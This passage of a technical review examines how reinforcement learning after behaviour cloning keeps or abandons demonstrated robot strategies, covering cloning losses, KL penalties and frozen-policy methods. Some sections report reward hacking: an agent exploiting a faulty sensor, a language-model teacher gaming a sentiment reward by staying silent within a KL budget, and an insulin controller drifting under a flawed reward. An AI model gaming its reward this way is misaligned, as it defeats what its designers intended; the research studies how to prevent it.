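Robot skills may be more durable. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such models forget little when they learn tasks one after another. This is compatible with the loss of general abilities, since a model could get worse at answering questions about images and still remember how to open a drawer. The result also fits the finding that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to change a policy relatively little.

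*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central failure mode when reinforcement learning follows pretraining, especially if the reward covers only a narrow part of what the model can do. One of its examples is an earlier Minecraft agent that made progress at first, then collapsed when its designers removed a penalty on KL divergence from the pretrained policy. That agent was not a vision-language-action model, and Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion weights, so it remains uncertain how often large robot models lose a demonstrated strategy in this way.

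### Telling damage from discovery

The success rate over the course of training is the easiest evidence to collect. If a better strategy gradually replaces the old one, the success rate should mostly hold steady or rise. A sharp fall soon after reinforcement learning begins suggests that training damaged the copied behaviour, even if success later exceeds its starting level. In the can task, success rose overall, which rules out a lasting loss of competence, but the robot may still have forgotten how to grasp before it learned to push.

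A final success rate can also hide earlier progress. Asayesh and colleagues tested several methods on a difficult simulated task of hanging a tool, where their cloned policy succeeded half the time. One method, which adds learned corrections to a cloned policy, reached 50% success after 200,000 steps but finished at 25%. Another, which uses a cloned policy to propose actions, reached 50% after 470,000 steps but finished at 0%. A third also finished at 0%. It left the cloned network's weights unchanged, so the network can't have forgotten anything, and the failure must come from how the added training steered it. The results don't show what went wrong in the other two.

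Tests that start late in the task can distinguish a skill the agent has lost from one it has only stopped using. For NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues had the rule-based program play until it reached a particular level, saved 200 of these games, and had the trained agents continue from there. They also tested agents in the seventh room of Montezuma's Revenge, because the starting policy had already learned to play from that room. During ordinary training, success in that room fell considerably. It began to improve when the agent started reaching the room again, after about 20 million steps, but never fully recovered.

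An engineer could test the can-moving robot the same way, by starting it with the can already in its gripper. If it still carries the can to the pot, it has kept at least that part of the demonstrated strategy, and its usual pushing looks more like a choice between two working methods. A second test could start with the open gripper around the can to check whether the robot can still grasp it.

Failure on these tests would be harder to interpret, because a robot that has found a better strategy may later forget the old one through disuse. Repeating the tests throughout training would help to show whether grasping deteriorated before pushing became common. If it did, the damage probably contributed to the switch, whereas a later decline would suggest that the robot forgot how to grasp after switching.

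## Losses and rewards that tie the learner to the demonstrations

An engineer who wants a robot to keep the demonstrated strategy can include similarity to the demonstrations in the reinforcement-learning objective. Researchers have done this by adding a loss, adding a reward, or periodically returning to cloning during reinforcement learning. Most wanted faster or steadier learning, so they usually measured success and seldom checked which strategy the trained robot used.

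### How strong a tie has to be

The earlier model of the can task gives a rough idea of the strength required. The robot grasps with probability p and otherwise pushes, and the two strategies succeed with probabilities G and P. If every demonstration shows a grasp, adding a cloning term with weight w to the expected return gives

pG + (1 − p)P + w ln p.

Raising p changes this total at the rate G − P + w/p, so if pushing succeeds more often than grasping, the total is highest when p is w/(P − G), or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. When 30% of grasps and 60% of pushes succeed, a weight of 0.3 or more keeps the robot grasping every time. With a weight of 0.1 it grasps in a third of attempts, and with 0.01 in about 3%.

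A tie to the demonstrations that is strong enough to preserve the grasp also lowers the robot's success rate to 30%, when it could have been 60%, at least until its grasping improves.

Because of that improvement, a temporary tie can have a lasting effect. If practice raises the success rate of grasping to 90% while the weight is high, grasping becomes more successful than pushing, which works 60% of the time, and the robot can keep grasping even after the weight falls to zero. If grasping never overtakes pushing, the robot has an incentive to switch as soon as the tie weakens.

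### A cloning loss with a filter

Nair and colleagues used a cloning loss to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks. They trained the policy with a critic and gave it 100 demonstrations, which a person had recorded in virtual reality. Each training batch contained 1,024 of the agent's own steps and 128 demonstrated ones. On the demonstrated steps they added the loss

L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖²,

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and a is the demonstrator's. Like cloning itself, this loss acts only in states that the demonstrators visited.

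Left on permanently, the loss also stops the agent from improving much on its teacher. The demonstrators sometimes dropped blocks, so Nair and colleagues added a condition that they call the Q-filter. It keeps the loss for a demonstrated pair only if

Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)),

that is, only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the agent's own.

Suppose the demonstrator moved the hand 5 cm in some state, and the critic's rating peaks at 9 cm and falls off equally on both sides. Without the filter, the policy settles between 5 and 9 cm. The critic rates any movement between 5 and 13 cm higher than the demonstrator's, so the filter removes the loss in that range and the policy can move to 9 cm.

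The same rule would stop training a robot to imitate grasping once the critic assigned a higher value to pushing. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.98, the value also used in these experiments, a reliable push was worth 0.545 and a reliable grasp 0.364. The filter therefore keeps the agent imitating demonstrated actions that earn more than its own, whatever strategy they belong to.

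The filter can also discard a demonstration too early, because the critic rates an action by what the current policy would achieve after it. If the robot has forgotten how to carry a can, closing the gripper on one no longer leads to success, and the critic may rate that action poorly. The filter would then discard the demonstration of the grasp, although the robot could have relearned how to carry the can.

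The stacking results below are success rates. One block is already in place at the start, so a tower of three requires two moves. The "per block" reward rises whenever a block reaches its place.

| Tower and reward | Loss and filter | Loss, filter and demonstrated starting states | Cloning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, success only | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% |
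| 3 blocks, success only | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 blocks, success only | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
| 4 blocks, per block | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, per block | 49% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6 blocks, per block | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

Reinforcement learning that started from a cloned policy but did not use the loss did no better than cloning alone. Nair and colleagues explain that the untrained critic destroyed the copied behaviour in the first round of training. Training the critic beforehand on stored data did not help.

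When the researchers removed the loss but left the demonstrations in the replay buffer, learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long. With four blocks, the agent placed one more block and then stopped. Each further move risked knocking over the tower and losing reward the agent already had, but with the loss it kept stacking. Removing only the filter slowed learning with three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers. These results come from five runs per method for three blocks, two for four or five, and one for six.

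The experiments show that the loss preserves the agent's success, particularly in the later stages of a long task. They are a poor test of whether the loss also preserves the demonstrated strategy, because an arm can hardly stack one block on another without lifting it.

### A loss that fades

Demonstration augmented policy gradient, or DAPG, is the method that Rajeswaran and colleagues developed for a simulated five-fingered hand. It starts from a cloned policy and then updates the weights with

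g = Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) A(s,a) + Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) wₖ.

The first sum runs over the agent's own attempts and the second over the demonstrations. At iteration k, the weight on every demonstrated action is

wₖ = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × the largest advantage in the agent's current batch.

Ideally, each demonstrated action would be weighted by its own advantage, but estimating that would take extra attempts at the task. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator's actions are at first at least as good as the agent's, and start each demonstrated action at a tenth of the weight of the agent's best action. They multiply this fraction by 0.95 at each iteration, so after 100 iterations it is 0.6% of its starting value. They let it fade so that the demonstrations would not bias a policy that had become as good as the demonstrators.

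Keeping the demonstrations in use for a while during reinforcement learning lets the agent learn from parts that were little help at first. A robot that can't yet pick up a hammer gains little from a recording of the swing, but the recording becomes useful once it can. Using the demonstrations only to set the starting weights would discard that information.

The hand has 24 joints. The four tasks were carrying a ball to a target, hammering in a nail, opening a latched door, and turning a pen to a given orientation. Each task had 25 demonstrations. For the first three, a person wearing a headset and a sensor glove performed the task in virtual reality. Turning a pen without a sense of touch proved too difficult, so the pen demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a shaped reward.

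The table gives the hours of simulated robot time each method needed to reach 90% success. The last column gives the value of 0.95ᵏ when DAPG reached 90%.

| Task | DAPG, success-only reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, success-only reward | Fading factor at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a ball | 5.8 | 98 | never | 7% |
| Hammering | 6.1 | 50 | never | 6% |
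| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | never | 12% |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 | 21% |

DAPG was 3.5 to 29 times as fast as training on a shaped reward. It also learned all four tasks before the method of Vecerik and colleagues, which keeps demonstrations in a replay buffer, had made noticeable progress.

How the hand moved is more relevant to strategy. Policies trained on shaped rewards held the fingers in odd positions, gripped the hammer awkwardly and used the wrist strangely to undo the latch. The DAPG policies moved the hand much more like a person would.

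The DAPG policies were also more robust. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the ball-carrying policies by changing the ball's size and mass, and the DAPG policy coped with considerably more variation than the policy trained on a shaped reward. When they also varied the ball during training, learning from the shaped reward failed to produce a robust policy in the time it had taken to master a single ball. DAPG succeeded, and its policy became even more robust. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the human strategies in the recordings, which already tolerate such differences.

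These results are the main evidence that a demonstrated strategy can persist through reinforcement learning. The policies reached 90% success when the fading factor was between 6% and 21%, so a weak tie to the demonstrations was apparently enough by then. At that point, another strategy could also have raised success by only ten percentage points at most.

However, Rajeswaran and colleagues judged human-likeness by watching video rather than measuring it. The pen task provides no evidence on this point because no human demonstrated it. They tested robustness only on the ball task, and a robust grasp may differ from the demonstrated one.

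The comparison is a larger problem, because the awkward policies had seen no demonstrations and had also trained on a different reward. Their movements may have been awkward because of the shaped rewards rather than the lack of demonstrations. Even if the demonstrations made the difference, starting from the cloned policy might have been enough without the fading loss. Training the same cloned policy on the same success-only reward, with the weight of the fading loss set to zero, would separate these explanations.

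### A reward for resemblance

Zhu and colleagues put the tie into the reward. At each step the agent receives

r = λ r_imitation + (1 − λ) r_task, with r_imitation = −ln(1 − D).

Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from a demonstration, and the imitation reward is capped at 10. The weight λ was 0.5 throughout training. On block stacking, values from 0.3 to 0.7 all worked well.

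Because the discriminator keeps learning, the imitation reward for a demonstrated behaviour grows as the agent uses that behaviour less. Suppose every demonstration shows a grasp and the agent grasps with probability p. An ideal discriminator given only the choice of strategy would produce an imitation reward of ln(1 + 1/p) for a grasp. This reward is 0.69 if the agent always grasps and 2.4 if it grasps once in ten attempts.

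The imitation reward applies throughout training, but a large enough task reward can outweigh it. A step that looks nothing like a demonstration gets an imitation reward of zero, with no further penalty. In the block-clearing task, where the agent adopted a new strategy, the task reward was 2 for each step with both blocks in the air and 1 for each step with one block stacked on the other. With λ at 0.5, a step with both blocks in the air had a combined reward of 1 even if it looked nothing like a demonstration, while a step with the blocks stacked had only about 0.85 even if the discriminator could not tell it from a demonstration. An unfamiliar strategy could therefore earn more reward overall if it got the blocks into the air sooner.

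The designer also chooses which aspects of the demonstration the agent is rewarded for matching. Zhu and colleagues normally left the arm's posture out of the discriminator's input. When they included the arm's full state on the stacking task, the agent learned to lift a block but not to stack it. They think the discriminator had relied on irrelevant details of how the arm moved.

An engineer could protect the demonstrated strategy for moving the can by including the can's height in the discriminator's inputs. The discriminator could then separate lifting from pushing while leaving the elbow free to move differently. It would still not detect anything outside its inputs, such as a grip that crushed the can. Zhu and colleagues did not use the method this way. They compared returns, and the mixed reward gave the highest return on five of their six tasks and tied with the task reward alone on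 block lifting.

### Demonstrations as a share of the critic's data

Gulcehre and colleagues' agent, R2D3, has a setting called the demonstration ratio, ρ. Each training batch contains 32 short sequences of steps, and each sequence comes from the demonstrations with probability ρ and otherwise from the agent's own experience. To find a good ratio, the researchers trained 120 agents, five for each combination of four ratios and six tasks.

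Low ratios did better overall. A ratio of 1/256, which puts a demonstrated sequence into about one batch in eight, was best on four tasks. On the other two, the ratio made little difference. A well-known earlier method had used 1/4. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that higher ratios may overfit the agent to the demonstrations, so it performs less well in new situations.

The ratio stays constant, so the agent trains on demonstrations throughout. But replaying them does not penalise the agent for acting differently, and on Wall Sensor Stack the agent exploited the faulty sensor while still training on correct demonstrations. The exploit can't have been easy to find, since only one of the five agents in the main runs made progress on the task.

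Gulcehre and colleagues later fixed the sensor and confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the blocks properly. The demonstrations had not prevented the exploit, but they were good enough to teach the intended strategy once the exploit was gone. Repairing such a flaw in the environment is probably more effective than adjusting the ratio.

### Alternating between cloning and reinforcement learning

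More recently, *IN-RIL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) performs one cloning update after every m reinforcement-learning updates until training ends. Values of m between 5 and 15 worked on most of the paper's tasks. When m is 10, one update in eleven is a cloning update.

Reward updates and imitation updates can undo each other, so Gao and colleagues separate them in one of two ways. One is gradient surgery, which removes the conflicting parts. Suppose a network has two weights, and that the reward improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and imitation in the direction (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which does not improve the reward. Gradient surgery first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, leaving (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The new sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both.

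The alternative is to use two networks. Cloning updates train the main network, while reinforcement learning trains a second one that corrects the main network's action.

The benefit of interleaving varied widely across 14 simulated tasks. On a difficult manipulation task called Transport, it raised the success rate of IDQL, an off-policy method, from 12% to 88%, but added only six points for DPPO, an on-policy method that already reached 89%. Interleaving raised success from 63% to 98% in a lamp-assembly task, while success fell from 95% to 94% in one version of a table-leg task.

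In these tests, DPPO did worse with an ordinary cloning loss than with nothing tying it to the demonstrations. It reached 41% rather than 89% on Transport, and 64% rather than 90% on another task, Square. This fits the warning by Nair and colleagues that a permanent cloning loss limits the agent's performance, although a different weight on the loss might have given better results.

Gao and colleagues also tracked the imitation loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts the demonstrators' actions. The loss rose steeply under reinforcement learning alone. Interleaving limited the rise, and the loss often fell again after an initial increase, even though cloning alone had stopped making progress before the second stage began.

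The imitation loss is the closest these experiments come to an automatic measure of whether an agent has kept the demonstrated behaviour, but it is an imperfect measure of strategy. A robot that follows the demonstrated path at twice the speed will have a high loss. A robot that has switched from grasping the can to pushing it may still predict the right action for states halfway through a grasp, which it no longer visits. When a second network corrects the main one, the main network can still imitate the demonstrations closely while the corrections turn its grasp into a push.

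Under the theory behind the method, success also takes priority over keeping the strategy. The theory implies that m should increase when the two gradients oppose each other more strongly, so that reinforcement learning can still make progress. Adjusting m this way would loosen the tie to the demonstrations just as the agent began to leave the demonstrated strategy. The experiments used a fixed m.

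### Real demonstrations as an anchor for simulated practice

Robots can practise cheaply in simulation, but they may then lose the ability to act on real camera images. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, use a cloning loss to prevent this. For each task they first cloned a policy on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. They then ran reinforcement learning in simulation with the loss

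L = L_RL + β L_cloning,

where the cloning term uses only the real demonstrations and β is constant.

They tested two vision-language-action models on a real robot arm that had to put objects in a bowl, push a cube of a named colour, and open and close a drawer. The table gives average success over the four tasks.

| Model | Cloning on real data | Cloning on real and simulated data | With anchored reinforcement learning |
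|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

The anchor contributed a good deal to this. On the bowl task, π₀.₅ succeeded 81.3% of the time with the full method, substantially less often without the cloning term in the second stage, and 6.3% of the time without real data in either stage. The sample is small, with one trained model per condition and 20 trials for each drawer task.

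Shi and colleagues counted completed tasks and did not assess how the robot moved. A robot could pass the drawer-opening test by grasping the handle or by keeping stable contact with it. The bowl task required a grasp, and π₀.₅ also earned a reward of 0.2 for grasping in simulation. Continued grasping on that task would be weak evidence that the anchor preserved the demonstrated strategy, because the reward already favoured it.

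Another reason to doubt that this anchor would keep a robot from pushing a can is that the cloning loss acts on real images, while reinforcement learning acts on simulated ones. A network that can distinguish the two could learn to push in simulation while still predicting a grasp for the real recordings. Its behaviour on a real table would then depend on how much of the simulated practice carried over. The improvement in real success suggests that much of it does, so a new strategy might too.

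### Staying near a pretrained model's proposals

The tie can also run to a model that has learned from the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues first trained a vision-language-action model on one to ten hours of demonstrations per task and then froze it. A small second policy receives the model's proposed action ã and outputs its own action a. Its training minimises

−Q(s, a) + β ‖a − ã‖².

Each action is a sequence of ten movements that lasts a fifth of a second. Because the model can propose an action in any state, the anchor to its proposals applies in every state the robot reaches, whereas a cloning loss applies only in demonstrated states. The anchor isn't weakened on a schedule, but the policy departs from the proposal wherever the critic predicts a large enough gain. If a person takes over the controls, their action replaces the proposal in the stored data.

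On a real robot that plugged in an Ethernet cable, removing the anchor reduced throughput more than removing any other part of the method. But the robot's technique still changed with the anchor in place. The pretrained model tended to approach the port, back away and try again. After reinforcement learning, the robot inserted the plug in one fluid movement. If the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled the plug until it slid in, which no demonstrator had done. Half of the robot's insertions were faster than the fastest demonstration.

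This is refinement with one new technique, much like the pancake robot's catch. The formula helps explain why this was possible despite the anchor. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the model's proposal, so a 1 mm departure incurs only a hundredth of the penalty for a 10 mm one. The proposal also changes with the robot's position, so a series of small departures can bring the robot to a state where the model proposes something different. An anchor of this kind should therefore preserve the broad movement better than the details of contact.

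Xu and colleagues compared their method with a stricter one, DSRL, which also freezes the pretrained model but learns only which random noise to feed into the model's action generator. The robot can therefore take only actions that the model could already produce. On the Ethernet task, DSRL succeeded about as often as their method but gained much less speed.

Such a restriction makes it harder for a robot to invent a technique, but training can still select a rare one. If a cloned model pushed the can in 2% of attempts, DSRL could learn to choose the noise that produces a push every time.

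## Penalties on distance from the cloned policy

An engineer can also penalise the learner when its action probabilities differ from those of the cloned policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies, multiplied by a strength β. Training maximises the expected return minus this penalty. For a simple choice between strategies, a short calculation gives the result.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

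Let π₀(y) be the probability that the cloned policy produces a particular attempt y, and let R(y) be the return of that attempt. The new policy π should maximise

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The probabilities must also sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

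R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every attempt, ln π(y) equals ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. Therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

The best policy is the cloned policy with each attempt reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with its return. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) covers sequences of choices, where the return still to come after an action, minus future penalties, replaces R(y). Any other policy scores lower by β times its expected total KL divergence from the best policy.

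Suppose the cloned policy pushes the can in 2% of attempts and grasps it in the rest. The discounted values are the same as earlier, 0.545 for a push and 0.364 for a grasp. The odds of a push start at 1 to 49, and the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies them by exp(0.181/β). The table shows the share of pushes under that policy. The last column uses the divergence with the two policies exchanged, which some researchers penalise instead.

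| β | Pushes, penalty D(π‖π₀) | Pushes, penalty D(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 89% |

The usual penalty, D(π‖π₀), is only ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, even if the robot gives up grasping completely. With a weak penalty, the robot therefore almost never grasps. The reversed penalty, D(π₀‖π), grows without limit as the probability of grasping approaches zero, so the robot always keeps some chance of grasping.

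Making the push twenty times rarer in the cloned policy reduces the penalty needed to keep it a minority strategy by less than half. If the robot starts with pushes in 2% of attempts, pushing becomes the majority strategy once β falls below 0.047, and if it starts with pushes in 0.1%, the threshold is 0.026.

### Why average KL is a poor measure of strategy

An engineer might track the KL divergence per step to see whether a robot is still doing the task as shown. But a robot can change its strategy at a single step. Suppose that in a 50-step episode one decision settles whether the robot grasps or pushes, and training raises the probability of pushing there from 2% to 98%. Everywhere else, the robot does what the cloned policy would do in the same state. The total divergence is

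0.98 ln(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.98) = 3.7 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Averaged over the episode, this is 0.07 per step.

Now suppose the robot still grasps, but training shifts each of its seven joint commands by half a standard deviation at every step. Shifting a normal distribution by d standard deviations gives a KL divergence of d²/2 nats, so the seven shifts add up to about 0.9 nats per step and 44 for the episode. This total is twelve times as large as before, even though the strategy is the same and the arm may only be approaching the can from slightly further left.

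A penalty on the total can therefore block the harmless shift in grasp and allow the switch to pushing. With β at 0.02, the shifted grasp loses 0.88 to the penalty, which is more than any grasp earns here. The switch to pushing loses 0.07 and gains 0.17.

The largest divergence at any single step would be more informative than the average, because the switch produces a spike of 3.7, compared with a steady 0.9. But the largest divergence would still miss a change of strategy spread over ten decisions at 0.37 each.

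### A penalty that preserved skills in Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) shows what such a penalty can do well. The researchers cloned a policy from about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained another network on 1,962 hours of labelled play to infer them. They then trained the policy further by cloning videos of the first few minutes of a game.

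The agent then trained by reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, earning rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes to make one. With the penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding rates for human players given the same goal and time were 57%, 15% and 12%.

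Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while practising the earlier steps. The comparison uses one run of each kind, with different learning rates. The unpenalised agent did not even learn to collect logs at the rate that suited the penalised one, so they lowered its rate to the best of five values. They suspect that the penalty also prevented large, harmful updates while the critic was still untrained.

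The penalty could protect only skills that the cloned policy already had. Starting from the general model, without the extra cloning on early play, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the very low probability that the general model would smelt iron even with the materials in hand. In a general point about sparse and misleading rewards, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that staying close to human play helps because people keep things they will need later, such as a crafting table, before there is any reward for doing so.

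Baker and colleagues meant to hold the agent to human strategies only temporarily. They started the penalty at a strength of 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations. A constant penalty kept the agent from optimising its reward if it was strong and failed to protect the agent's skills if it was weak. Because the penalty faded, the agent could eventually maximise reward however far that took it from the cloned policy.

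There are some signs that the agent departed from the strategies it was shown. The researchers rewarded coal and torches because they expected a human player to use them, but the agent rarely burned coal or placed torches. It sometimes used old wooden pickaxes as fuel instead. The researchers do not report how often the players in the videos did the same, so the agent may have copied this behavior.

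### Staying close without a penalty

The formula for the penalised optimum helps to explain why on-policy training tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty. When only success is rewarded and there is no discounting, the best policy approaches the cloned policy with its failed attempts removed as β shrinks towards zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient reaches the same kind of solution without a penalty, namely the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Their proof assumes that the set of outputs is finite and that any mixture of two policies in the family is also in the family. A neural network need not satisfy the second assumption.

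The theorem also describes a learner that eventually stops failing. Li and colleagues' robot reached only 61% success on the can task, so pushing could still have had an advantage in reliability when training ended.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested what causes the tendency. On science questions, they compared two methods that learn from the model's own answers with two that learn from fixed answers. Only one method in each pair also trained on wrong answers. The model moved less and forgot less under both methods that used its own answers, whether or not they also used wrong ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised training pushes the model to spread its probability over all the answers it is given, whereas reinforcement learning samples from the model's current behaviour.

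In the experiment with handwritten digits, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much of an older task the network forgot. For language models, it explained 71%. Both results are about the loss of other abilities, not a change of strategy on the task being trained.

Li and colleagues removed the usual KL penalty to save memory, since training no longer had to keep a copy of the starting model, and because they thought the penalty might limit the exploration of new behaviours. They did not repeat the can experiment with the penalty, so nobody knows whether it would have preserved the grasp. If the cloned policy pushes in 2% of attempts, 60% of pushes and 30% of grasps succeed, and there is no discounting, the penalty's coefficient β would have to be at least 0.077 to keep pushes below half of all attempts.

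*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* examines how reinforcement learning changes the weights of robot models that produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. Much of the change occurs in small modules whose only input is how far the noise removal has progressed. In the model π₀.₅, between 6 and 30 directions account for 95% of the change in these modules, compared with 250 to 650 after behaviour cloning.

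The researchers then restored the original weights in different parts of the trained networks. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, average success was 60.8% before reinforcement learning and 86.3% after it. It was 80.9% when they kept only the trained modules and 66.6% when they kept only the other trained weights. Most of the gain thus came from the modules, whose adjustments do not depend directly on the camera image or the instruction.

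Such a simple change could still alter the strategy. For example, a constant adjustment could make a gripper close too early in every scene and turn many grasps into pushes. Simple updates are also not a sign that reinforcement learning makes cautious changes, since cloning produces them too when it removes noise in the same few stages. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, and neither study tracked strategies.

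### Steering or correcting a frozen policy

An engineer can also freeze the cloned policy and train only a small addition to it. This prevents forgetting in the frozen network, but what the robot can do depends on the addition.

One option, often called latent-space steering, is to freeze the policy and train only the choice of the random noise it turns into movements, as DSRL does. This limits which movements the robot can make but not how often it makes each one, so a rare push can still become the usual strategy.

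Restricting the noise to ordinary values may not help either. Suppose a single noise value z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, decides the strategy. If the robot pushes whenever z is above 2.05, which happens 2% of the time, a limit of 2 prevents pushing. But if it pushes when z is between 0 and 0.05, which is about equally rare, the limit doesn't prevent it. The engineer would have to sample the frozen policy's behavior to find out which case applies.

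The other option is a residual policy, which adds a correction to each action the frozen policy proposes. The correction can produce movements the frozen policy never would, so engineers usually limit its size. Small corrections can still accumulate. If each one moves the hand by up to 1 cm, and the frozen policy undoes a fifth of any deviation at every step, the hand can end up 5 cm off course. That may be enough for the gripper to miss the can and push it instead.

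A tighter limit would prevent this, but it would also prevent larger improvements to the grasp. The engineer could instead set a separate limit for each direction of movement, for example letting the wrist turn freely while keeping the hand within 1 cm of its proposed path. To do this, the engineer would need to know which parts of the movement make it a grasp.

### When the imitator allows what the demonstrator would not

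All these methods measure or limit distance from the cloned policy, which is only an estimate of the demonstrator's policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the difference between the two can make a KL penalty fail even when the cloned policy is a very good imitation.

Part of the argument is that KL divergence is infinite when a policy sometimes takes an action that the reference policy never takes. Suppose the demonstrator never pushes and the cloned policy pushes 2% of the time. The divergence of the demonstrator from the cloned policy is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, so cloning appears to have worked well. A trained policy identical to the cloned one has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes pushes.

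More demonstrations reduce the problem slowly. An imitator that has seen 1,000 grasps and no pushes can't be certain that the demonstrator never pushes. A standard estimate, which treats every push rate as equally likely at the start, gives a push a probability of 1 in 1,002. A policy that always pushes then has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator. After a million grasps, the divergence is 13.8 nats, so a thousand times as much data only doubles it.

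In an unfamiliar situation, even that increase may not occur. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue reward as effectively as possible. The recordings contain no such event, so they provide no evidence against the variant. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight, and a policy that behaves this way after the event diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats. This limit does not depend on how long the episode lasts or how carefully the demonstrator behaved.

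The argument is worrying only if policies with nearly maximal reward are bad and new events are easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues give reasons to expect both, and prove that simple new events keep arising no matter how much data the imitator has seen. But no real imitator weighs every computable hypothesis, so the researchers tested part of the argument with a language model, Mixtral, as both the imitator and the starting policy.

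The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and another copy of Mixtral played the student. A separate program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies, with half marks for an empty reply. At first the researchers tried a fixed KL penalty per token (a word or part of a word). Once the agent found a successful strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to stop this also prevented learning. They therefore gave the agent a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

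With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. The agent used much of its budget in the first few replies to establish the silence. Continuing it then used very little, because a language model gives high probability to continuing a pattern. With 10 nats, the agent established the silence only some of the time. A policy within 10 nats can make an outcome certain if the imitator produces it about once in 22,000 attempts, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. In comparisons judged by another language model, the original teacher was rated better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

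When the researchers made the conversation longer without increasing the budget, the share of silent replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the divergence per token was lower. They therefore recommend that engineers count total KL divergence. The switch from grasping to pushing, at 3.7 nats, would fit easily within either budget.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that a demonstrator would rarely or never show, while incurring only a small penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish that the most rewarding policies are generally simple. A robot may also be less able to settle into a simple pattern, because objects slip and its policy has to keep reacting.

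The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and assigns each action its lowest probability under any of them. If the set includes the correct hypothesis, any action the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero, and an agent with a finite KL budget cannot take it. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, in which case the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

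Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. An engineer might approximate it by cloning several policies and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action. If one clone pushes in 2% of attempts and another in 0.01%, the penalty for always pushing is 9.2 nats using the lower figure, compared with 3.9 using the higher. Cohen and colleagues see such a group of models as a possible step forward, but they are reluctant to rely on it where a failure could be catastrophic, because all the models might make the same mistake.

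### Penalties on where the agent goes

Another approach is to penalise the states that an agent reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed this in *Correlated Proxies* a few months before Cohen and colleagues published their argument, so it is not a direct reply. They compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted.

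Their example of an insulin controller for diabetes patients shows the difference. The flawed reward includes the cost of insulin, so the trained controller gives slightly less insulin than the original at each step. Over time, the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy reflects this drift, while a penalty on actions reflects only the small changes in dose.

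Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the reward used in training correlates with what the designer really wants, at least in the states and actions of the original policy. If r is this correlation, they prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [measured improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

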